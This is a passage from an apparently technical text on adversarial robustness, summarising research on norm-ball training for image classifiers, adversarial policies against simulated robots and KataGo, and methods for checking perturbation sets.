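Norm-ball training helped against unforeseen attacks, but raising ε from 4 to 32 lowered the score against them by ten points while improving the score against L∞ attacks. A designer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have concluded that the larger ball was better. Training on the L∞ and L2 balls together took twice the computation and improved very little on L2 training alone.

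In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published an expanded version of the paper with nineteen attacks, eight of which make up its main test. Under these eight attacks, a standard network, ResNet-50, classified an average of 1.6% of images correctly after ordinary training, 10.0% after L∞ training and 13.9% after L2 training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, reached 19.2%, even though an L∞ attack reduced its accuracy to zero. This average overstates its robustness to an attacker who can choose the method, because it scored 39.1% against images warped by an optimizer but 0% against an attack on JPEG compression.

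Some changes to training did help. On small images, adding PixMix, which varies the training images, to L∞ training with ε = 4 raised average accuracy under attack from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy without an attack also rose. Another method replaced the norm ball with a set bounded by an estimate of how different two images look to a person, which raised the average from 22.6% to 26.2% on a smaller version of the test.

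All of these attacks are simulated. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) warns that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions such as blur has correlated only weakly with robustness to natural changes in images. A good score against simulated attacks therefore shows that robustness extends beyond the training set, but not that it extends to real snow.

### An adversary that only moves its own body

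Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied an attack that a set of observation errors cannot describe. In one of their simulated two-robot games, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversary controls the blocker's joints but can't tamper with the runner's sensors or motors. The simulator computes the results of the blocker's movements, so everything the runner observes is accurate and physically possible.

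The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The adversary trained for 20 million and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner by always showing the blocker in a typical starting pose. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, although it lost to a normal blocker more often than before. The adversary had therefore won by affecting what the runner saw, in games the runner clearly could have won. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result.

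A norm ball around the true state limits observation error, but the runner observes the blocker accurately, so there is no error to limit. A designer could instead centre the ball on what the runner would see if the blocker stood normally. Gleave and colleagues didn't measure how far the fallen blocker is from that observation, but parts of a humanoid on the ground can be a metre or more from their standing positions. A ball large enough to include the fallen blocker would also include impossible observations, such as detached limbs and bodies below the floor.

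The correct set is much simpler if the perturbation δ is the list of commands to the blocker's joints. The limits of its motors then form a box that is the same in every state, and the simulator determines which poses can follow. Gleave and colleagues similarly point out that a pedestrian can change what a car's camera records but can't make a building disappear. A designer who wants to include other road users can let the adversary choose how they walk, steer and brake, instead of describing every camera image that could result. This requires a simulator that models their movements and appearance accurately.

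Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner. The box of allowed joint commands was correct, but the runner's training had covered only one way of using it.

### A perfectly known set

In Go, the rules define the feasible set exactly, so nobody has to estimate it, and the adversary can't make an illegal move. A player may place a stone on any empty point, apart from a few forbidden moves, such as those that repeat an earlier position. The state therefore has to include a record of earlier positions.

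*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human in ordinary games. KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in *visits*. The adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, even though amateurs easily beat the adversary. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the ring. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, but doesn't detect the threat in time.

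KataGo's developer then added a small share of training games that started from positions of this kind, and the original adversary stopped winning. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. They then trained adversaries against each finished program. The last column gives the computation used to train the adversary as a percentage of that used to train the program it attacked.

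| Defence | Adversary | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate | Relative computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
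| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Continued from the eighth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Continued from the eighth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Started from an early version | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Started from an early version | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

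Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the move would repeat an earlier position. The other attacks in the table are all variants of the ring. They look much alike to a human and are equally easy for a human to stop, but a defence against one variant often failed against the next.

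The alternating training offered some protection. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and attacking the final version at high visits took much more compute. But the final version was somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the 2022 network from which it started won 66% of games against it at equal search.

Weak adversaries can make a policy look robust. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did relatively badly against the version of KataGo it was trying to exploit. Yet the last adversary beat all three versions, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries did badly because they got stuck during training, not because those versions were harder to beat.

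Both the search and the policy's limited ability to generalize contributed to these results, since KataGo trained against many ring attacks and still failed to learn a general defence. More varied attacks might help with both problems, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster attack methods and training against a whole population of opponents, as GRAD does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds varied attacks with less computation. It uses a *quality-diversity* search, which collects many different strong attacks instead of a single best one, and doesn't have to train an adversary.

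No later test of KataGo against newly trained adversaries appears to have been published, so it isn't known whether its current networks do better.

### Checks on a feasible set

A developer can first replay recorded runs of the real machine and count the perturbations that fall outside the set. Suppose the lane-keeping car's wheels were at 4°, the policy commanded 0° and the wheels turned to −1°. The perturbation was −1°, but the set allowed only −0.5° to 4°. Either the wheels can turn faster than the designer assumed or the angle sensor is inaccurate. Each perturbation's distance from the set also gives the value of d_t in the earlier bound.

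The recordings must be separate from any data used to estimate the set. Counting runs is also better than counting time steps, since errors in neighbouring steps are often related. If 300 independent runs contain no disturbance outside the set, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar runs would contain one. This bound may not hold for a deliberate attacker or for weather missing from the recordings. The test also can't detect that the set is too large, or that the designer forgot about other drivers if the recordings contain only steering errors.

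Testing the finished policy on a wider set shows how much a mistake in the limits would matter. The developer can relax one limit at a time, for example by letting the car's wheels turn 6° per step instead of 4.5°, and train an adversary for each version. If the return hardly changes, a modest error in that limit is probably harmless. A large drop is harder to interpret, because the wider set may contain impossible perturbations or make the task unsolvable. The range of perturbation sizes tested also matters. One of the classifiers that Kang and colleagues trained on an L2 ball seemed to resist warped images at small distortions but failed at larger ones. Widening a limit only tests larger disturbances of the same kind, so the developer should also test other kinds of attack.

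To check the search, the developer can freeze the policy and train new adversaries against it. Any adversary that succeeds proves that the policy has a weakness within the set, but if all fail, the policy may be robust or the adversaries may be poor. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 configurations of one learned adversary and found that settings effective against one defence often failed against others. It therefore recommends tuning the adversary separately for each defence. It also reports the average result over the most harmful fraction of attackers, which depends less on a single lucky attacker than the minimum result does.

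Starting every adversary from scratch isn't enough either. At 4,096 visits, the adversary that started from an early version won 4% of games against the final KataGo from the alternating training, while the one that continued from the eighth-round adversary won 59%. A developer should try both types of starting point and confirm that the same procedure can find a known weakness in an undefended policy.

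Finally, the developer can plot the policy's worst measured return against the size of the set. If each set contains the previous one but the measured return rises by more than chance would explain, the adversary has missed an attack in the larger set that it found in a smaller one. The attacks on the water plant's detector with five and seven meters showed this inconsistency. Retesting every attack from the smaller sets in the larger ones corrects it, but doesn't find attacks that every search has missed.

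The curve shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses at a particular limit. If it collapses just beyond the limit used in training, the developer needs to know that limit precisely. Determining which set matches reality takes measurements or knowledge of the physics, because the curve can't show it.
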